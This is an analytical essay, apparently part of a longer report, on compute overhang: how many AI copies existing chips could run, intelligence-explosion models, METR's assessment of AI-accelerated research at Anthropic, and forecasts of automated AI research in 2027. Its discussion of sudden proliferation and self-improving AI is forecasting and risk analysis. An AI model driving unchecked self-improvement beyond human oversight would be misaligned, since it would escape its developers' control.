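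3. **Use the energy limit.** By Landauer's bound, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations than that.
4. **Measure communication.** How much information brain cells can send one another may limit how much computation they can usefully do.

Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the work, concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. The chips sold by the end of 2025 can do about 4 × 10^22 operations per second at their peak, which gives:

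| Operations per second for one brain | Copies |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 billion |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 400 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 40 million |
| 10^17 | 400,000 |
| 10^21 | 40 |

Correcting for real conditions changes the result less than choosing a different row does. If 80% of the chips are running and they reach 30% of their peak speed, the 40 million falls to about 10 million.

Memory could matter more. A model that needs one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take up 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Copies running on the same group of chips can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own working memory, and nobody knows how much a human-level system would use.

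Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for human-level AI with the right software, which may be very hard to write. The most common mistake is to read this as the amount that human-level AI will need. The first successful program could need a thousand times more, or it could need less than 10^15 FLOP/s if evolution did not make the brain efficient at office work.

### Dividing the output of real chips

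We can avoid the brain altogether by starting from the text that chips can produce. For the Blackwell racks, Epoch AI based its estimates on Kimi K2.6 and on users who each receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed they find acceptable. Dividing those estimates by 35 gives the number of separate streams of text:

| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Tokens written per second | Streams |
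|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The range overlaps with the brain-based one, but this is no confirmation. Apart from reading the prompt and attention, a Kimi stream at this speed needs

2 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 35 = 2.2 × 10^12 operations per second

or about a 450th of Carlsmith's figure. The estimate also leaves out all chips outside those racks.

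A stream is one flow of text from one model. It is not a worker, because the model cannot do everything a worker does. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested six models far stronger than Kimi K2.6, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for an employee. A stronger model may also need more computation per token, which would reduce the number of streams.

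A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that the memory shipped through 2027 could hold 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Together with the table, this suggests that the choice of model and its context length matter more than a year or two of chip production.

### From text to working days

To convert a model's output into an equivalent amount of labour, we need to know how many tokens equal one day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) tries two answers, and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day.

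The first uses the speed of thought, about 380 words a minute. In an eight-hour day that comes to roughly 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would equal

19 × 10^12 / 240,000 = 80 million workers

The second estimate uses tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the same token output would match the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. This combined estimate applies only to tasks GPT-5 could do.

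The second answer is better because it compares finished work. A token of an AI's reasoning may achieve much less than a token's worth of human thought. In translation, however, it achieves more, since GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would think through.

Epoch AI also applied the brain method to OpenAI's hardware. At 10^25 operations a day in total and 10^15 per second for each brain, the method gives a little over 100,000 workers. The article says this is about 500 times lower than its own estimate of 7 million, but the actual ratio is about 60. Even that overstates the gap, because the brain method counts minds that work around the clock. They are equivalent to about 350,000 workers on eight-hour days, a twentieth of 7 million.

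Estimates of the number of copies depend heavily on what counts as a copy. By the same conversion, one stream of 35 tokens a second writes 3 million tokens in 24 hours, which equals about 13 workers if measured by the speed of human thought and 0.4 to 4 if measured by the METR tasks. Owners can also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027 predicted that a leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. They would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but would be better suited to work in which each step depends on the last. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar prediction of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Comparing such numbers requires checking the speed and working hours behind each one.

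Seven million workers would be a small addition to a world workforce of several billion but a very large one to AI research, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. The first effects of an overhang therefore depend heavily on whether the hardware's owners use the copies for ordinary business or to improve AI.

### The chips left over from training

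Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy, so the developer owns the means to run many copies on the day training ends. A LessWrong user made this argument in devrandom's *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). Meta trained Llama 3 on clusters of about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can write about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version, so at 40 tokens a second per copy, one cluster can run

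24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies

The size of the model hardly matters. Training on D tokens takes 6ND operations over a time T, while writing r tokens a second takes 2Nr operations a second. If the chips work equally well at both, the number of copies is

(6ND / T) / (2Nr) = 3D / (Tr)

and the number of parameters, N, drops out. For the largest Llama 3 model, D was 15.6 trillion tokens, and the reported chip-hours imply about 78 days on 16,384 chips. At 40 tokens a second the result is about 170,000 copies. There are so many because the model read 2.3 million tokens a second during training. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times the computation in the same time uses ten times the text, and so leaves room for ten times as many copies.

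This overhang can arise even if hardware is the bottleneck, as in Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case. The developer may need every available chip to train the first human-level AI and then have thousands of times more hardware than it takes to run one copy. The 2010 argument does not account for this because it covers only the hardware for running a system.

devrandom's calculation overestimates how many copies could work on long tasks, because servers run out of memory before they run out of computing power. An eight-chip H100 server running Kimi K2.6 has room for about 31 conversations of 128,000 tokens each. The 3,000 servers in a 24,000-chip cluster could hold about 93,000 such conversations, roughly a thirteenth of devrandom's figure.

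It is harder to judge what a million copies could achieve together. devrandom expects them to form a "collective superintelligence" because identical copies understand one another's text and can all receive the same update. One commenter on the post disagreed, saying that combining many copies of GPT-4 had brought only small gains in intelligence. The commenter expected large groups of copies to work like human organisations, which get more done than one person but aren't much smarter. Another objected that identical copies have the same blind spots.

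They also disagreed about learning. If each copy learns a different job, merging what they have learned may damage older skills. But large training runs already combine updates from thousands of chips working on different data, and a copy can pass on most of what it finds out in a short written summary. The judgment about GPT-4 is weak evidence about later models, which developers have trained to work as agents. The objection about shared blind spots is more relevant to later models, because it applies to copies of any model.

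### Longer reasoning, fewer copies

Developers have increasingly improved results by letting a finished model reason for longer. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this shrinks the overhang. If a model reaches human level only by using 100 times as much computation on each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks at once. Devrandom's 1.2 million copies would become 12,000, or their number would stay the same and each would work 100 times more slowly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them no faster than people.

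The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do some hour-long programming tasks for $1 to $10, while an engineer costs $50 to $100. With 100 times as much reasoning, the cost would be $100 to $1,000, or 1 to 20 times the engineer's pay. Ord sees an advantage in this, because policymakers and safety researchers could study such systems before companies could afford to use them widely.

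That period might be short. The price data of Gundlach and colleagues imply that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of fixed ability about 3.2-fold a year, and the stock of chips grows about 2.6-fold. Together they raise the possible number of copies 8.3-fold a year, which makes up for a factor of 100 in

ln 100 / ln 8.3 = 2.2 years

Longer reasoning would therefore spread the arrival over about two years, if both trends continued. It would not keep the systems rare.

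Developers can also use long reasoning during training, by letting a model work on problems at length and then training a new model to reach the same answers more quickly. If this works well, the new model needs little extra computation per task, which removes most of the reduction in how many copies the hardware can run. Ord considers both uses of long reasoning and thinks this one could bring advanced AI sooner, with less warning to outsiders.

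### Racing ahead to avoid an overhang

Some people concerned about AI's dangers argue that developers should advance as fast as possible. They reason that if the smartest systems always need most of the world's chips, no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of such systems, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this argument in 2023. Sandberg considered a related idea in 2010, removing the limits on software early, but thought this would presumably be very hard.

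If racing brings human-level software forward by two years, the world will have about a seventh (1/2.6^2) of the computing power it would otherwise have had when the software arrived. On Carlsmith's estimate, that would be enough for 6 million copies instead of 40 million. The overhang would be much smaller but still very large, and safety researchers would have two years less to prepare.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, reject this case for racing ahead. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. An AI that takes up a large share of the world's hardware might be just smart enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster systems could soon follow. They note that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small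 city, while a person uses about 100 watts, as much as a large light bulb. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 needed about 23 gigawatts, enough for 230 million people at that rate, so there is plenty of room to improve efficiency.

How soon the thousand systems would follow is less clear. If running costs keep falling 3.2-fold a year, a thousandfold gain on fixed hardware would take about six years. The threshold argument therefore holds only if AI greatly speeds up the research while nearly all the chips are busy running that one AI.

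Their second objection does not need this assumption. If training a system takes more hardware than running it, a race still ends with a large cluster free to run copies of the system. Racing can therefore reduce the overhang caused by late software, but not the overhang caused by training.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that encountering ever smarter AIs as quickly as possible would teach people to make them safe. Nobody can yet make an AI robustly care about what its developers want, and some of the research needed has to proceed step by step. The main disagreement here is whether early experience helps. There is a reason to want stronger systems sooner if safety researchers learn mostly from the strongest ones available, but not if the problem needs years of theory.

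Finally, they call Altman's use of the argument an excuse, because he then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His motives do not make the argument wrong, but his behaviour conflicts with it. Anyone who wants a small overhang should want software to advance quickly and hardware slowly, and the large AI companies are advancing both.

### What happened after pauses elsewhere

The same reasoning appears in debates about pausing AI development. If governments banned progress for five years while chips kept improving, developers could immediately train much larger models once the ban ended, and abilities might jump back to their old trend. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress, the main input kept improving, and rapid catching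 up followed.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Apart from a record in 1947, little changed until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend before stalling again. Few people invested in record cars, so the delay may partly reflect a lack of interest.

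Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but for a different reason. Their progress paused because the next design needed three changes at once, while earlier ones had needed only one, and no outside event held it back. The US prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933 was a real ban that ended, but Heninger found no usable cost data, and people drank less after it than before it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, one more possible case came up, the US navy between the world wars, but Heninger thought it had different causes.

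Heninger suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and workers especially are slow to return. A ban also reduces demand for the inputs, so they improve less. He compares AI with nuclear power, whose construction costs fell in the 1960s before stricter regulation raised them. Supporters hope that looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that would immediately return costs to the old trend.

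A reader of AI Impacts objected that a ban stops the research that limits progress in most technologies, but progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The strength of this objection depends on who buys the chips. Before 2022 gamers bought most GPUs, so a ban on AI would hardly have slowed GPU development. AI chip designers now buy most of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so a ban would remove much of the reason to improve either. Most advanced logic dies still go into phones and ordinary processors, whose buyers would keep paying for better dies.

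Even if price-performance kept improving by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year, the same budget would buy only 3.7 to 5.4 times as much computing power for a training run after five years. The computing power used in leading runs has grown fivefold a year, so that increase would equal about 10 to 13 months of growth. For a larger increase, developers would have to spend much more than before or take over chips that companies had meanwhile bought to run older models.

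If researchers kept improving methods during the ban and efficiency rose threefold a year, it would be 243 times higher after five years. They could not test most of those methods at full scale, so the true gain would be smaller. The size of the overhang after a pause therefore depends less on chip progress than on whether the ban covers research as well as large training runs. Heninger seems right that catching up should not be the default forecast, but his examples are too few and too unlike AI to rule out catching up.

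### From overhang to shortage

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Newman argues that AI grew so quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 because most of what it needed already existed. Factories made nearly 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. The internet held vast amounts of text, and most office work already took place on computers. He compares this with the web, which spread rapidly in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

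In Newman's view, spare computing capacity was running out by May 2026. Demand grew faster than supply because agents can work for hours on one request and an engineer may run many at once. He cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. After that, manufacturers can no longer supply more chips for AI by making fewer for everyone else.

Other evidence from 2026 supports him. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* quotes a SemiAnalysis researcher who says there are too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the big cloud companies would spend more if they could get the chips, and lists TSMC's 3-nanometre production among the tightest limits. SemiAnalysis may gain from talk of scarcity, but Epoch AI also said in November that demand still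 exceeded supply.

Developers train on the largest clusters they can afford, their models improve step by step, and every new chip is sold. This resembles the gradual scenario in Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument, but growth has been much faster than they expected. They thought the number of AI copies would at first grow about 1.4-fold a year, the pace of Moore's law. The stock of AI chips grew 2.9-fold in 2025, because companies raised their spending and diverted factories from other products.

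If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain is roughly right, the hardware to match it arrived before the software. A single H100, on sale since 2022, exceeds that rate at its peak, yet four years later there was still no model that could fully replace an employee.

There can be an overhang even during a shortage, because owners can move busy chips to other work. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reports that OpenAI shut down Sora, its video service, to use the computing power elsewhere. Owners would do the same on a far larger scale for a system that could replace skilled workers, as long as the new work earned more than the old. Newman's evidence therefore limits how fast the number of copies could grow after the first few months, once owners had switched every suitable chip, but it does little to limit how many copies there could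 be by then.

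## Turning the estimates into a forecast of when advanced AI arrives

Forecasters combine hardware and software into a single measure, effective compute, then estimate how much of it advanced AI needs. At recent rates, the leading developers' effective compute grows 12- to 24-fold a year, and it might still grow three- to sixfold without new chips. In November 2026, the forecasting group behind AI 2027 concluded that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. That date depends heavily on one assessment of one company, and on how much researchers can achieve without more chips for experiments.

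### Three cases

OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, and training efficiency improves roughly three- to sixfold a year. Effective compute therefore grows 12- to 24-fold a year (4 × 3 to 4 × 6). In the second case, hardware growth slows to 2.5 times a year, and in the third it stops.

| Hardware growth per year | Effective compute per year | After three years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
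|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 to 24 times | 1,700 to 14,000 times | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 to 15 times | 420 to 3,400 times | 2.6 to 3.4 years |
| None | 3 to 6 times | 27 to 216 times | 3.9 to 6.3 years |

Slower hardware growth delays a thousandfold increase by only five to eight months. Stopping it adds between 1.7 and 3.5 years.

The last row is probably too optimistic if people do all the research. Developers achieved those efficiency gains while their hardware was growing. They need chips to test ideas, and some of the gains appear only in larger training runs.

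### From effective compute to abilities

The weakest step is estimating how much effective compute a given ability needs. On Ho and colleagues' scale, effective compute growing 12 to 24 times a year raises a model's ability score by 0.42 to 0.53 a year, or 40% to 50% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But nobody knows what score a model would need to replace a company's researchers.

As with Moravec's estimate for the brain, fast growth reduces the effect that uncertainty about the compute requirement has on the forecast date. If two forecasters disagree about the requirement by a factor of a million, and effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 24 a year, their dates differ by 4.3 to 5.6 years. With fixed hardware, they differ by 7.7 to 12.6 years.

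The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, first based the requirement on METR's time horizons, asking what horizon would make a company prefer firing its software engineers to giving up AI for coding. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge it is unclear which horizon this is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also report strong disagreement about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises.

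A single judgement can move the forecast date by months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Kokotajlo thought horizons were doubling every four months, so a threefold cut brings the date forward by 4 × log2(3), or about six months.

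The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts one from the speed-up, so a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5, and estimates how often the result doubles. This measure is closer to what forecasters want to know, but they still have to judge how large a speed-up would make the programmers unnecessary.

### Whether software alone could drive fast progress

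Once AI can do all the work of AI research, better software means more or better automated researchers, who improve the software further. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether this loop could accelerate on a fixed set of chips. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and guesses that millions of automated researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

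What happens next depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. Each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and 1.5 times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, hard case | Months | Papers needed, easy case | Months |
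|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows in the hard case. In the easy case, the times add up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, by which point the formula gives infinite efficiency, though real progress would hit physical limits first.

Forethought calls the deciding quantity r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes

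2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. So progress could be very fast for a while even without an explosion.

Epoch AI's estimates of r, which Forethought cites, are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers. The range for image recognition, 0.8 to 2.4, includes values at which progress would slow. In these estimates, Epoch AI also attributes all of the improvement to researchers, although computers were getting faster throughout. If faster computers helped researchers find better methods, r would be lower on fixed hardware.

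### How many chips a new idea needs

Forethought considers the need for experiments a major obstacle. If hardware is fixed, a million automated researchers would have no more chips for tests than the people they replace, and training each new model can take months. But Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) presents evidence on how large the experiments have to be. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computation used in the paper that introduced it, where the paper gave enough detail. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation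 because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run, though some of these still needed many chips at once.

About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. But among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the amount has grown 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about a month. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so even a tenth of them could run about 170 such experiments at once.

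These figures understate how much computing power research takes. Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and most of the later tests that showed an idea still works in large models. The catalogue also omits training after pretraining and the leading companies' secret methods. It is good evidence that people can find useful ideas on a few chips, but it only weakly supports the claim that a company could pick the right ones without large tests.

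### Replacing chips with research effort

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments, both starting at 1 and equally important, a common formula for the rate of progress is

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how much faster research goes when labour rises and the chips stay the same.

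| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 270 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.5, adding automated researchers can at most double the pace of software progress, while at 1 or above there is no limit. The dispute over a software explosion therefore depends largely on this elasticity, and published estimates of it range from no substitution to easy substitution.

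Forethought in effect replies that K can grow without new chips, because each experiment needs less computing power. That works if small experiments predict results in large models. Gundlach and colleagues' tests suggest that they do for most recent improvements to transformers, but not for the largest gains.

### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that Forethought's toy model combines. Efficiency is how much research AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. A software explosion needs both to rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, whereas capability gains alone spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

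For efficiency, the test resembles Forethought's:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research staff)

Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.36-fold a year. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into 2.5-fold a year, which gives r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so efficiency must grow more than 2.36-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' price estimate of 3.2-fold gives an r of 1.36, but the bottom of their range gives 0.5. The sixfold estimate for training implies only about a 2.4-fold yearly fall in the cost of running a model, which is the cost that matters for automated researchers, so it gives an r of almost exactly 1.

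Returns for capability exceed the same threshold of 1 by a wider margin, at 3.45. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining research work. That assumption is based on 96 tasks with known completion times, and it may not hold for less clearly defined work, such as choosing which problem to study.

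Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. This share is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement among published estimates and the model leaves out the need for experiments. The more useful result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

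### AI research at Anthropic

AI is already speeding up its own development, with people still involved. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal test results, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

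The estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement.

Because growth compounds, doubling its pace squares the yearly growth factor rather than doubling it. If effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, it would grow 144-fold (12^2) at twice the pace. If hardware still grew fourfold a year, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold instead of threefold, which is 3.3 times its old pace (ln 36 / ln 3). Starting from 24-fold growth in effective compute, the same calculation gives 2.8 times.

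In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates that software progress has sped up by a factor of two to three. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, staff reported a factor of 12.

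The squaring also magnifies errors. By the same steps, and before any adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to researchers working 1.4 to 28 times as fast. A factor of ten is therefore compatible with the evidence, but the evidence is too imprecise to establish it.

An estimate based on Anthropic's code output is lower but firmer. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers' output more than doubled under every model tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

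Some acceleration has other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability, apparently because developers began training models to reason. That probably explains little of METR's result, since most of the speed-up on Ho and colleagues' scale came soon after METR's comparison period began in March 2024.

### The forecast for 2027

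The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

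Their main milestone is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They reach a date in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
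| Extend how much each point of ability adds to the speed of research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

All the group's forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

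The methods agree fairly well, but most depend on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic, so an error about Anthropic would shift several dates together. The full model also did not predict the 1.7 estimate, and Lifland and colleagues have not worked out why.

Recent history favours forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Professional-level forecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some people also changed their forecasts after METR's assessment. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

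All of the group's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and that assumption may already be wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists press reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI has joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace without committing to specific measures.

### The case for slower arrival

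The best recent case against 2027 is *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings but then changed position. The central objection is that METR ruled out extra computation for training but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computing power would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

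Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's equation, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the company scales up its experiments to match. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did. If it did, the acceleration depends partly on new chips, and limited supplies of memory and power would slow it down. The remaining part would still be a large effect.

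The second objection concerns the staff polls. Tadepalli calculates that a researcher who worked seven times as fast because of AI should prefer losing 91% of the chips for experiments to losing AI. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast, and that overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI asked about the gain over an older AI model rather than over no AI, and the two companies may differ. But a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than one about how many times faster they work.

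*My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is only about 1.15 times as fast. As further evidence, Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's recent models have nearly caught up with the leaders, which is hard to explain if better internal models now decide who is ahead.

The last objection seems strongest to me against the forecast that AI will beat experts at everything, and it doesn't affect the forecast about AI research. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at an AI company. An automated AI researcher might still need data from hospitals, courts or factories to master the work done there, and collecting it could take years. METR's assessment doesn't cover that step. So the evidence for automated AI research in 2027 is considerably better than for superhuman ability in every field soon afterwards.

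### Errors that move the date

Many forecasts count a gain twice. Time horizons grow because of both better software and more training computation, so multiplying their growth by hardware growth counts the added computation twice. Tadepalli's capability estimate avoids this by including only the 46% due to software, which lowers it from 7.5 to 3.45. Adding a further speed-up for AI's help to an efficiency trend measured in 2026 is also double counting, because AI was already helping when the trend was measured.

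Extending a trend past its limit is just as common. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, they will be using every AI chip by about the end of 2029, so the 12- to 24-fold case must end before then. Time horizons have no clear limit, but forecasts of them depend heavily on the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, and also considers a return to the earlier seven months. Starting from one hour, the time horizon after three years would reach about 1,250 hours (seven months of full-time work) at the faster rate and 35 hours at the slower one.

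Treating peak capacity as usable makes AI seem closer than it is. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could in theory do

1.74 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^29 operations in a year

Training in 16 bits at 40% of peak uses only a fifth of the company's total of 10^29 operations. If one training run gets a tenth of the chips, a share invented for illustration, it has 2 × 10^27 operations, a fiftieth of the total. If effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 24 a year, a forecast that treats the total as available to one run will be 15 to 19 months too early.
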